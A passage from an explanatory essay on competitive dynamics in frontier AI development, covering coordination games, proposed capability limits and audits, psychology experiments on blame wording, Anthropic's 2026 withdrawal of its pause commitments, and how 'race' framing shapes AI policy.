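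The proposal mainly assumes a stag hunt, because shared limits and a shared measure would help companies that are willing to hold back if others do. A company that was sure going further would harm it would not need others to adopt the same limit, though it might still want the milestones as a guide to the danger. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would sign up and then look for reasons to decide that its own safeguards were sufficient. Downes calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He would be right if each company judged its own safeguards and faced no penalty for being too lenient, but his criticism would be much weaker if an outsider judged them.

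On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own perplexity figures and said he was eager to work on shared ones. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on perplexity. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it is measured at the end of the first stage of training, before the model learns through reinforcement learning to do things such as write code and solve science problems. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would encourage companies to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

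For example, a company facing a limit of 4 could stop the first stage at 4.1 and spend the computing power it saved on the later stage. It would keep its promise and still build a more capable system. Fishery regulators met the same problem when they limited the number of boats and owners bought bigger engines.

Kaplan's last two objections matter only if some companies would want to get around the limit, so they don't apply to a race that harms its winner. They are very serious in a prisoner's dilemma, because every company would get around it. In a stag hunt, a company that trusts its rivals doesn't want to, but each company knows that the others could, which lowers its trust. If trust falls from 60% to 40% in the earlier example, both companies go back to racing even though neither wanted to cheat. Kaplan objects to how the limit is measured, and a better measure might answer his objections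 without changing the rest of the proposal. Pachocki had already suggested combining perplexity with other measurements.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation, which would also work in a prisoner's dilemma because a law can carry fines and so doesn't depend on companies trusting each other. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. A law would cover only companies within its jurisdiction, so a race between countries would also need a treaty.

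Both laws and voluntary limits depend on outsiders being able to check what companies do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. This is an assurance remedy, and a stronger one than hiring an auditor who has no deadline.

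An earlier assessment shows how hard this can be. The independent evaluator METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. In a race, the details that would best convince a rival may also help that rival catch up. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing only a verdict, as METR largely did, but then the rival has to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

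## Who is held responsible

Fines, audits and laws can apply only to real people or companies, not to Moloch. If the name leads people to blame the wrong party, or nobody, they may lose interest in remedies that could work.

Two opposite predictions sound reasonable. One is that people who blame the demon will blame decision-makers less. The reader who thanked Alexander for the idea that so much is "the fault of no one" may also go easier on a chief executive who cuts safety testing. The other is that people will get angry at a villain, and that anger will lead them to sign petitions and write to politicians more often than a payoff table would.

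The two predictions can both be right or both be wrong. Someone may forgive the executives and still campaign for a law. Blame also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, so a person may blame competition more without blaming any company less. Nobody seems to have tested this with Moloch, but several experiments have tested similar questions.

### Who toppled the candle?

In the first study in *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010), 236 Stanford students read about Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire as she gets up from dinner in a restaurant. In one version, she topples a candle and ignites the tablecloth. In the other, the candle topples and the tablecloth ignites. The researchers call the first wording agentive because a person is the subject of the verb. It is not an agent metaphor, since Mrs Smith really is an agent. The students rated her blame and decided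 how much of the restaurant's $1,500 loss she should pay.

In the second study, another 179 students also learned that an independent panel had rated her blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. In the third, 589 people online judged a famous moment from the 2004 Super Bowl, when Janet Jackson's costume came apart during a dance with Justin Timberlake. They read either that he tore the bodice or that the bodice tore.

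| Average judgement | Agentive wording | Non-agentive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Smith's blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Mrs Smith's payment | $935 | $689 |
| Mrs Smith's payment, with a panel's rating of her blame | $731 | $578 |
| Timberlake's share of the blame | 39% | 30% |
| Share of the blame put down to chance | 34% | 43% |
| Timberlake's fine | $88,818 | $57,989 |

The wording affected the payment even when a panel had already rated the blame. Raising the panel's rating from 1 to 4 added $189 to the average payment, and the agentive wording added $153. In the Super Bowl study, watching a video of the incident did not reliably change the effect of the wording.

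The Super Bowl results are the closest parallel to a demon absorbing blame, because some blame moved from a person to something that is not a person. With the non-agentive wording, people assigned about 8 points less blame to Timberlake and 9 points more to chance, while Jackson's share hardly changed. However, the researchers required the shares to add up to 100%, so anyone who blamed Timberlake less had to blame something or someone else more. If people could rate the blame due to Moloch and to a company separately, they might blame Moloch without blaming the company any less.

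As with the stock market commentary, readers may also have taken the wording as a hint about what the writer thought. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge this possibility. If an insider says that a safety promise "eroded", listeners may likewise think that nobody could have kept it.

The effect on Mrs Smith has replicated fairly well. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated both restaurant studies and confirmed the results with a large sample of English speakers in the United States. Croatian students who read the story in their own language showed a smaller effect on blame and no effect on the payment.

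Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether wording affects blame. Fausey and Boroditsky examined the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913 and found guilty verdicts in 76% of cases with the phrase "broke it" and 70% of those with "it broke", but the defendants in the first group may have been guiltier. Judgements can also shape wording. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports that people who thought an act was intentional were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, examined more than 22,000 accounts of personal conflicts on a forum where users decide whether the writer was in the wrong. The verdict was correlated with how writers used the passive voice and whether they described themselves as acting or acted upon.

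For an AI company, the comparable sentences would be "The managers dropped the pledge" and "The pledge eroded". On this evidence, readers should blame the managers somewhat less after reading the second, which doesn't personify anything. "Moloch took the pledge" names an agent, but one that nobody can fine. Readers might blame the managers as little as they would after reading "The pledge eroded", or they might get angrier than they would after reading either of the other sentences.

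### When the tool becomes the artist

Another experiment did add a fictional agent, or at least an exaggerated one. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500 and said an artificial intelligence had created it. The Paris collective Obvious had chosen, printed and marketed the picture, and kept all the money. Robbie Barrat, a teenager who had shared code that Obvious apparently reused, received nothing.

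Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, asked how such language affects people's views of everyone involved. The reported statistics suggest that their main experiment had about 320 participants. Some read about an artist who used an AI as a tool, and others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. In some versions the artwork sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

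Participants who read about an AI artist gave the AI more responsibility and the human artist less, which fits the absorption prediction. But they also gave more responsibility to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. When they divided $400,000 in earnings or fines among the humans, the artist's share fell and the technologist's rose. Treating the AI as an agent moved responsibility from the artist to the technologist, although Epstein and colleagues had thought it might reduce everyone's responsibility.

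The paper reports a p-value of 0.0004 for the AI's extra responsibility, but its test statistic implies about 0.01 on a two-tailed test, which is still good evidence. A bigger problem is that the two stories differed in more than tone. The AI artist did more on its own than the AI tool did, so participants may have been right to hold the human artist less responsible.

The researchers also found that assigning more responsibility to an AI need not mean assigning less to a person. In an earlier study, participants with a more humanlike view of the AI than most gave it more responsibility (4.75 against 3.03), but they gave the artist no less.

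Blame for what an AI does can pass to its maker, but Moloch has no maker. The closest equivalents are the legislators, investors and customers who shape what companies gain by racing. If the pattern carried over to Moloch, using the name might shift blame from the companies to the governments that could restrain them. Governments may deserve some of that blame, but a company that lobbied against restraint would receive less than it deserves.

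### Guilty people and helpless people

The second prediction depends on how having an enemy helps people. In *An Existential Function of Enemyship*, Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild (2010) argue that people exaggerate an enemy's power when they feel unable to control the dangers around them, because one powerful enemy is easier to face than many hazards that could strike at random.

Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* describes two of the four studies. In one, conducted during the 2008 presidential campaign, students in Kansas considered how much control they had over either serious matters, such as catching a disease, or trivial ones, such as how much television they watched. Those who thought about serious matters believed more strongly that the opposing candidate's side was rigging voting machines. In the other, students who read that the government could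 not cope with crime and recession were more likely to blame a personal enemy for misfortunes in their own lives.

Sullivan and colleagues also found that when people felt they lacked control, thinking about an enemy of uncertain power made the world seem less risky and restored some of their sense of control. Picturing a confusing set of incentives as a single opponent, Moloch, might offer the same comfort, but that comfort could lead people to act more or less. Motro and Sullivan add in *Could two negative emotions be a positive?* that research on enemies had focused on this sense of control and paid too little attention to anger.

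*A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, 2012) measured comfort and willingness to act in the same experiment. The researchers told 64 students either that young Americans like themselves were the main cause of climate change, or that scientists did not know the cause. Some students then rated how much oil companies contributed to climate change, and others rated the contribution of the Amish, a religious community that avoids much modern technology. Finally, the students answered questions about themselves on scales from 1 to 6.

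| Stated cause of climate change | Group they could blame | Guilt | Control over their lives | Willingness to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young Americans | The Amish | 4.25 | 4.92 | 3.57 |
| Young Americans | Oil companies | 3.17 | 3.94 | 2.74 |
| Unknown | The Amish | 2.95 | 4.11 | 2.89 |
| Unknown | Oil companies | 4.17 | 4.81 | 3.32 |

Among students who had read that their own generation was responsible, those who could blame oil companies felt less guilty and were less willing to help. Among students who had read that the cause was unknown, those who could blame oil companies felt more in control. They were also more willing to help, but chance could easily explain that difference. They felt guiltier too, which the researchers had not expected.

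An engineer at an AI company who feels partly responsible for the race resembles the students who read about their own generation, while a member of the public who cannot understand why nobody stops is more like the other students. If Moloch works the way the oil companies did, the name could ease the engineer's guilt and make the member of the public feel less helpless, without reliably leading either to act.

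The estimates are rough because each group had only about 16 students. Offering the Amish as a scapegoat did not reduce students' guilt, and Rothschild and colleagues conclude that a scapegoat has to look capable of causing the harm. Moloch looks capable of anything, but his audience knows that he does not exist, so he may not work as a scapegoat. Finally, oil companies do contribute to climate change, so students who blamed them were partly just being accurate.

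### What the signatories said

In *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how participants in the AI debate assign blame. In spring 2023 they sent 143 emails to early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

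Almost none of the contributors signed the letter hoping for an actual six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of it. Many signatories instead wanted to alert regulators and the public, or to make it easier for developers to slow down. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious".

Many signatories did not demonise the developers, and several pointed to competition. Phillip Isola, who had worked at OpenAI as a visiting researcher, said it was "all happening because of competition", including incentives to gain power as well as money. Benjamin Kuipers, another computer scientist, said the companies did not want to destroy the world but feared that one winner might take the whole market. He also thought a pause unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to join. His explanation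 combines the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma with the mistrust in a stag hunt.

The technology executive Alessandro Perilli put more weight on personal ambition. He spoke of a "once-in-a-lifetime chance to be the person that delivers Artificial General Intelligence" and doubted that anyone with that chance would let ethicists get in the way. On his account, a leader might race even if the company had little to gain.

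Only Max Tegmark mentioned Moloch by name, as he did in his interview with Lex Fridman. Struckman and Kupiec added the metaphor to what everyone else said. They open with lines from "Howl", write that Moloch "pulls the strings", and say that some signatories hoped to resist "Moloch-fueled forces". A reader who skims the paper could easily conclude that AI experts had explained the race as the work of a demon, though nearly all of them talked about markets, incentives and trust.

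So these signatories did not need the name Moloch to excuse the developers. The name may still have an effect, but only one of them used it, which is too few for a comparison. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Everyone they heard from had signed the letter, and they had made a special effort to reach people connected with their own university. The interviewees also approved how the paper represented them, which helps accuracy but may have softened what they said about colleagues.

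### Responsibility without guilt

On the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account, whether it is fair to hold developers responsible for a race they are caught in depends on the kind of responsibility. Her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her home. Sandy finds a flat she can afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance and she doesn't have it. She and her children may become homeless even though everyone she dealt with followed the normal rules.

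Under what Young calls the liability model, people are responsible for a harm if they caused it knowingly and voluntarily. People use this model to judge past actions and separate the guilty from everyone else. It works for a landlord who illegally turns Sandy away because of her race, but not for a housing market in which thousands of lawful decisions leave her with nowhere to live.

Young proposed a social connection model for such cases, in which everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility concerns what they do next, and they can have it without being guilty of anything. Both models can apply to the same situation, so a person who shares responsibility for the housing market can also be liable for a particular act of discrimination.

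Young thought that how much each person has to do depends on their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they can act through an organisation. A chief executive has more power over an AI race than a customer does, and shareholders benefit from it. The public has a strong interest in avoiding a catastrophe but little direct control. Employees can act together, as the 1,200 who signed the petition for an international framework did.

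Young wrote about injustices such as homelessness and sweatshops, not the risk of a future disaster, but her distinction between guilt and responsibility still helps with the phrase "the fault of no one". Many people may be responsible for getting out of a multipolar trap even if nobody is guilty of creating it. A reader who takes Moloch as the complete explanation can easily miss that responsibility.

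In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum challenged this refusal to blame people for shared injustices. She argued that if someone can ignore such a responsibility and never be at fault, the responsibility has no force. An AI executive who inherits a dangerous race in January may be blameless, but that is harder to say in December if the executive has spent the year fighting every proposal to slow the race.

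### If one company had held back

A company accused of racing can often reply that the race would have continued without it. Testing that claim requires asking what would have changed if that company alone had held back.

If a careful company's work adds a 1% chance of catastrophe and each of its four rivals adds 2%, the total risk is 8.7%, assuming the chances are independent. If the careful company stops and its rivals carry on exactly as before, the risk falls to 7.8%, so its decision makes a difference.

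But if the careful company stops, its rivals might hire its staff, win its customers and face less pressure to match its safeguards. If this raises each rival's risk from 2% to 2.5%, the total becomes 9.6%, and stopping has made things worse. The break-even point is about 2.25%. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could leave the world less safe is a claim that rivals' risk would rise past a break-even point like this. That may be true, but it depends on how the rivals would respond, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to assume they would respond badly.

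The test can also leave no one responsible. Suppose any one of the five systems would certainly cause the catastrophe on its own. Each company could then truthfully say that holding back alone would have changed nothing. Five burglars could say the same if four would have been enough to carry out the burglary, but a court would still convict them all. In such cases it makes sense to ask what would have happened if everyone had held back, and what each of them did to bring about the harm.

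The test also does not show whether a company has broken its word. A company that breaks a promise can wrong the people who relied on that promise, even if the risk stays the same.

### Three accounts of a withdrawn promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In the personified version of the story, the demon Moloch wanted these commitments and took them. This version captures the idea that the company gave up something it valued, but it does not explain why this happened in 2026 rather than 2024, or who agreed to it.

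An account based on incentives can do better because Anthropic explained its reasons. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the original version, from September 2023, was meant to make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It was also meant to encourage other companies to adopt similar rules and to create agreement about the risks, so that governments would act before the required safeguards became too hard for one company to provide.

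Some of this worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. But three things went wrong:

- **Tests of dangerous abilities gave unclear answers.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. Those tests could not show that it was high either, and slower laboratory studies finished only after newer models had come out.
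- **Governments moved slowly.** American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **The safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company.** Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Only part of this is a coordination failure. A company with no rivals would still have had trouble interpreting its biology tests. It would also have been unable to achieve the strictest security, but it could have waited until that changed. Competition puts a company that waits at a disadvantage. The "Moloch" metaphor describes that pressure but obscures the problem of interpreting the tests, which better science might solve without any agreement among the companies.

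Anthropic also had more than one option under these incentives. It says it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a clause from an earlier version of the policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

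That clause weakens the argument from competition, because it already covered the case where a reckless rival reached the threshold first. It did not apply if Anthropic got there first with rivals close behind. Under the old policy, the company would then have had to stop until one of them crossed the threshold. Under the new one, it promises to delay only if it has a clear lead. The change therefore matters most in a close race, which is also where a promise to stop would have hurt Anthropic most.

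In the third account, people made a choice. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Dario Amodei was chief executive. Holden Karnofsky, who had not worked at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, argued for the change. Sam Bowman, another employee, defended it and wrote, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

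As Zvi presents it, Karnofsky's defence rests only partly on competition from rivals. He also thought binding commitments were a mistake because a company has to choose them before it knows enough, and may later regret them. One could accept or reject this judgement about running a company under uncertainty even in an industry with no race.

The critics focused on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an earlier exchange, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had called the conditions for a pause "very clear" and dismissed a doubter's comments as lazy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. The original policy did allow revisions. Ruben Bloom recalled that staff had once reassured him that Anthropic would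 not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then pointed to the scaling policy when that assurance lapsed. He had expected "competitive pressures" to wear down such commitments, but he still complained about the people who made them.

Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should be held responsible. Zvi largely agreed. He gave the company credit for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its promise later, but argued that people had relied on the promise and that future agreements between companies would now be harder to reach. The researcher known as davidad disagreed, writing that voluntary slowdowns had made sense while they might have led to an international agreement, but that by 2026 racing was the better choice for most people alive.

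Supporters and opponents of the change were partly answering different questions. One commenter observed that opponents mostly talked about duties and supporters about consequences. If pausing alone would have increased the danger, Anthropic may have chosen the safer course and still owe something to those who joined, funded or trusted it because of the promise.

Both sides used the same metaphor. In a passage quoted by Semafor, a board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and Habryka said employees had told him that the policy bound them to a mast. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens' song but expects it to make him want to steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and leave him there even if he tries to get free.

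Although the story has dangerous creatures in it, it keeps attention on the sailors. It also shows the limits of an appeal to incentives, because Anthropic wrote its original policy knowing that competitors would tempt it to go faster. That temptation explains why the company wanted to drop its commitment, but doesn't by itself justify doing so. Karnofsky's argument is better suited to justifying the change, since it amounts to saying that the company made the commitment before it knew where the dangers were.

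Later events don't settle the dispute. Anthropic had published three further versions of the policy by 26 May 2026, so it was clearly open to change. Zvi promised to admit he was wrong if the company paused for a long time at a serious cost. Its partial pause that September, after the security incidents, showed that it could stop some training for a while, but that is less than he had asked for.

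### The turn to names in autumn 2026

By autumn, some prominent critics were directing their complaints at particular companies and the people who worked there. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, called both it and OpenAI irresponsible, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the danger then rose sharply, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and did slow down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

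Coxon's criticism of both companies is compatible with a structural explanation, in which each behaves irresponsibly because it fears the other. A bad culture is a different explanation, since managers can change how their own company works without waiting for a rival to do the same.

On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio addressed the employees in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026). Young's model helps explain why someone might appeal to staff who have done nothing wrong. These employees have skills the companies need, many are well paid, and they can act as a group.

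Each employee can use the same defence as the companies. If one safety researcher resigns, the company may hire somebody who worries less, and the risk could go up. If most of them resign, the company may be unable to show regulators or customers that its systems are safe. An employee might therefore be willing to leave with the others but not alone. Like the groundwater users near Los Angeles, employees could make a pledge that takes effect only when enough of them have signed.

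The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, organised a statement on 18 November that singled out Anthropic, calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the February decision. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) named Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

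Tegmark's name on the list suggests that someone who blames Moloch can still hold companies responsible. In 2023 he blamed Moloch and described the companies' leaders as idealists, but three years later he was willing to hold one of those companies to account. He may have changed his mind about the company, or he may have believed all along that people caught in a coordination failure still make choices.

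Focusing on one company has its own risks. Young warned that looking for the guilty party can let everyone else feel innocent, and a reader of the statement might conclude that Anthropic's competitors were safer. The signatories also ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead.

The February decision gave critics of Anthropic something specific to cite because the company had made a specific promise. If critics punish only broken promises, companies will learn to make vague ones or none. If nobody punishes broken promises, a company's promise gives its rivals no reason to slow down, and in a stag hunt everyone keeps racing. Critics can partly avoid these problems by judging every company on the same conduct, such as how long it tests a model and whether it lets outsiders check the results,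 and by treating a broken promise as an additional fault.

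## The policy version: "the race"

Politicians hardly ever mention Moloch. When they explain why AI development cannot slow down, they usually talk about a race. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause described an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Neither document mentions Moloch, although Sriram Krishnan, who had reread Alexander's essay in 2023, was advising the White House on AI when it published the plan.

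The letter and the Action Plan both describe a race but recommend opposite responses. The letter calls for all the companies in the race to pause for a while, with governments imposing a moratorium if they refuse. The Action Plan describes a race between countries and recommends winning it by cutting regulation, building data centres and exporting American AI to allies. It also calls for research on how AI systems work and how to control them, so a government that wants to win may still care about safety.

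AI companies use racing language too, sometimes without the word "race". Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) wanted the United States to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI" and warned that advanced chips could let the Chinese Communist Party "close the gap". In a pair of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task now is to avoid squandering their advantage.

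It is harder to say how common the race framing is overall. *Mainframes* (2020), by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. The study predates ChatGPT, and the share may be different now.

### Four kinds of race

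"Race" appears in several stock phrases that suggest different endings and remedies.

| Phrase | Who competes | How it ends | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Named rivals | One of them wins | Go faster |
| Arms race | Hostile states | War, exhaustion or a treaty | Deterrence or arms control |
| Race to the bottom | Companies or governments with standards to lower | Everyone has low standards | A minimum standard for all |
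| Race to the top | Companies or governments with standards to raise | Everyone has high standards | Reward whoever goes first |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long said he wants a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the idea with an example from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

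The invisible hand is the benign counterpart to Moloch, since in both cases competition produces a result nobody arranged, but here the result is good. Whether the result is good or bad depends on what competitors are rewarded for. Job candidates can reward a practice they can see, such as publishing safety research, but they cannot easily tell how carefully a company handles a model it has not released. Amodei's evidence is his experience of recruiting. He also admits a tension in the strategy, which works best for the leading company even though being ahead speeds up the whole field.

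### A process with runners and a prize

People often talk about the race as if it had a will, saying that it drives companies, forces governments to act and will not wait for regulators. Used this way, "the race", much like "Moloch", can stand in for the people who made a decision. "The race forced an early release", for example, leaves out the manager who approved it.

But a race has named runners, so anyone looking for someone to blame will blame the other runner. It also has a prize, which makes winning look like a solution. A runner who is afraid of losing can always try to run faster, an option the Moloch metaphor doesn't offer because nobody can defeat Moloch by making sacrifices faster than everyone else. A president can also explain a promise to beat China to voters more easily than a promise to beat a multipolar trap.

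The metaphor also hides the risk that rivals share. A company that loses control of a powerful AI system could harm its competitors and everyone else, whereas a sprinter who falls does not injure the runners in the other lanes. Most races also have a finish line. The White House compared AI with the space race, which Americans remember as ending with the Moon landing in 1969. But the Action Plan's measure of success is having the largest AI ecosystem, and a country can lead by that measure one year and fall behind the next.

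### Why race talk might be dangerous

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge published the best-known warning, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, in 2018. They distinguished the danger of talking about a race from the dangers of running one and of someone winning it.

Talk of a race can do damage even if nobody races. Deciding what AI should be for takes time and public argument, and a country that thinks it is in a race has little patience for either. Researchers who raise doubts may look disloyal. If a race does start, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety, and governments may come closer to conflict. A company or country that wins could have great power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers and politicians should instead describe AI as a shared priority for the good of the world.

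They argue from reasoning and historical comparison, and don't measure how the word "race" affects anyone's decisions. Matthijs Maas's 2023 review, *AI is Like…*, doesn't measure this either, but it shows how many alternatives there are. Maas collected 55 metaphors and analogies for AI and grouped them by what they describe, such as what AI is, how people relate to it and what effects it has. They include AI as a critical strategic asset, which fits the Action Plan, and AI as a global priority for shared good, which fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's proposal.

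Maas was particularly interested in law. When a court or legislature adopts a metaphor, that choice can determine which existing rules apply. For example, officials who classify advanced AI as a strategic asset will look to export controls and secrecy rules, while those who classify it as a consumer product will look to safety standards and compensation for injuries. But officials may also pick the metaphor that suits the rules they already wanted.

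A survey experiment comes closer to measuring how race language affects public opinion. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about an AI arms race with China, and they published the results in *American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Everyone read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. One group then read a nationalist argument for staying ahead, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a comparison group read no argument.

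They then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so that the United States would not fall behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard with China to avoid the dangers. On average, people mildly agreed with both, and their ratings of the two were almost unrelated. The group that had read about the dangers of an arms race favoured cooperation over investment, while the other groups supported the two about equally.

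This suggests that "arms race" does not push people towards a single policy, and that the argument that comes with it matters more. But every participant read the phrase, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without it. Researchers could test this by describing the same American and Chinese projects as "the AI race" to half the participants and as "AI development" to the other half. If the wording moved support for a policy from 50% to 55%, which is about the effect we would expect from the wider research on metaphor, they would need nearly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

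### Is China in the same race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), asking whether it was real. Many American politicians and executives assumed that China was racing to build superintelligence and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive advantage. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was making an all-out effort to build it. Its policies had focused more on applying AI across the economy. He also worried that American companies benefited from the story, because a government that fears losing is less likely to regulate them, and that the story might lead China to start racing.

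However, the United States and China are competing over AI whether or not anyone calls it a race. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has said its aim is artificial general intelligence. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies offer free models that take customers from American companies. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the host said American policymakers had to encourage enough innovation to keep an advantage over China while also preventing a security catastrophe and reassuring a sceptical public.

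These positions are less opposed than they seem. "Race" implies that the competitors share a goal, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence challenges that claim. Two countries can compete hard for customers, chips and engineers while wanting different things from AI. But they can also be in a prisoner's dilemma without a shared goal, if each fears what the other could do with a military lead. Whether or not the competition is called a race, an American official needs evidence about particular Chinese projects and safeguards to judge how worried to be about China.

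### How talk could start a race

Race talk can produce the race it describes if the competitors are in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, each player should be careful only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will be. Suppose a government is 60% sure that its rival will be careful, and then the rival's leader gives a speech promising to win. The government thinks a careful rival would give that speech 50% of the time, to please voters, and a reckless one would give it 90% of the time. The speech lowers the government's confidence to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.36), or about 45%, so it speeds up. The rival now sees a country that is racing, though its own leader may have been thinking only of voters.

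The speech would change nothing if the government thought every leader talked this way, since its confidence would stay at 60%. It also wouldn't matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where both countries would race anyway. So talk of a race is most dangerous between rivals who are close to trusting each other and take each other's speeches seriously.

A leader who promises to win can also make it harder for themselves to slow down. Suppose that slowing down would lose the leader 1.5 units of support at home. In the stag hunt, being careful alongside a careful rival was worth 4, and now it is worth 2.5. Going fast against a careful rival is still worth 3. If both leaders have made this promise, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still prefer holding back together (2.5) to racing together (2), but each would now do better by going fast even if they trusted the other to be careful.

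It is hard to prove that this has happened, as the Cold War "missile gap" illustrates. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a gap in the Soviet Union's favour. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. The United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force later in the decade. The mistaken belief in a gap may have contributed to the Soviet build-up, but so may the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which gave Soviet leaders their own reasons to want more missiles.

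For AI, the best evidence would be records showing that officials raised a budget or dropped a safety rule because of a rival's speech. Without such records, researchers could look at timing, since a speech cannot have caused spending that began before it. They would also have to account for new model releases, because a surprisingly good foreign model can prompt both speeches and spending in the same month, even if the speeches caused none of the spending.

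Three days after the White House published the Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. He did not use the language of a race, but public replies like this show very little about what Chinese laboratories were doing.

### The exchange of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said they wanted to slow down, while the president said he wanted to win. Amodei was the first, on Saturday 12 September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. Earlier that year he had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would keep going.

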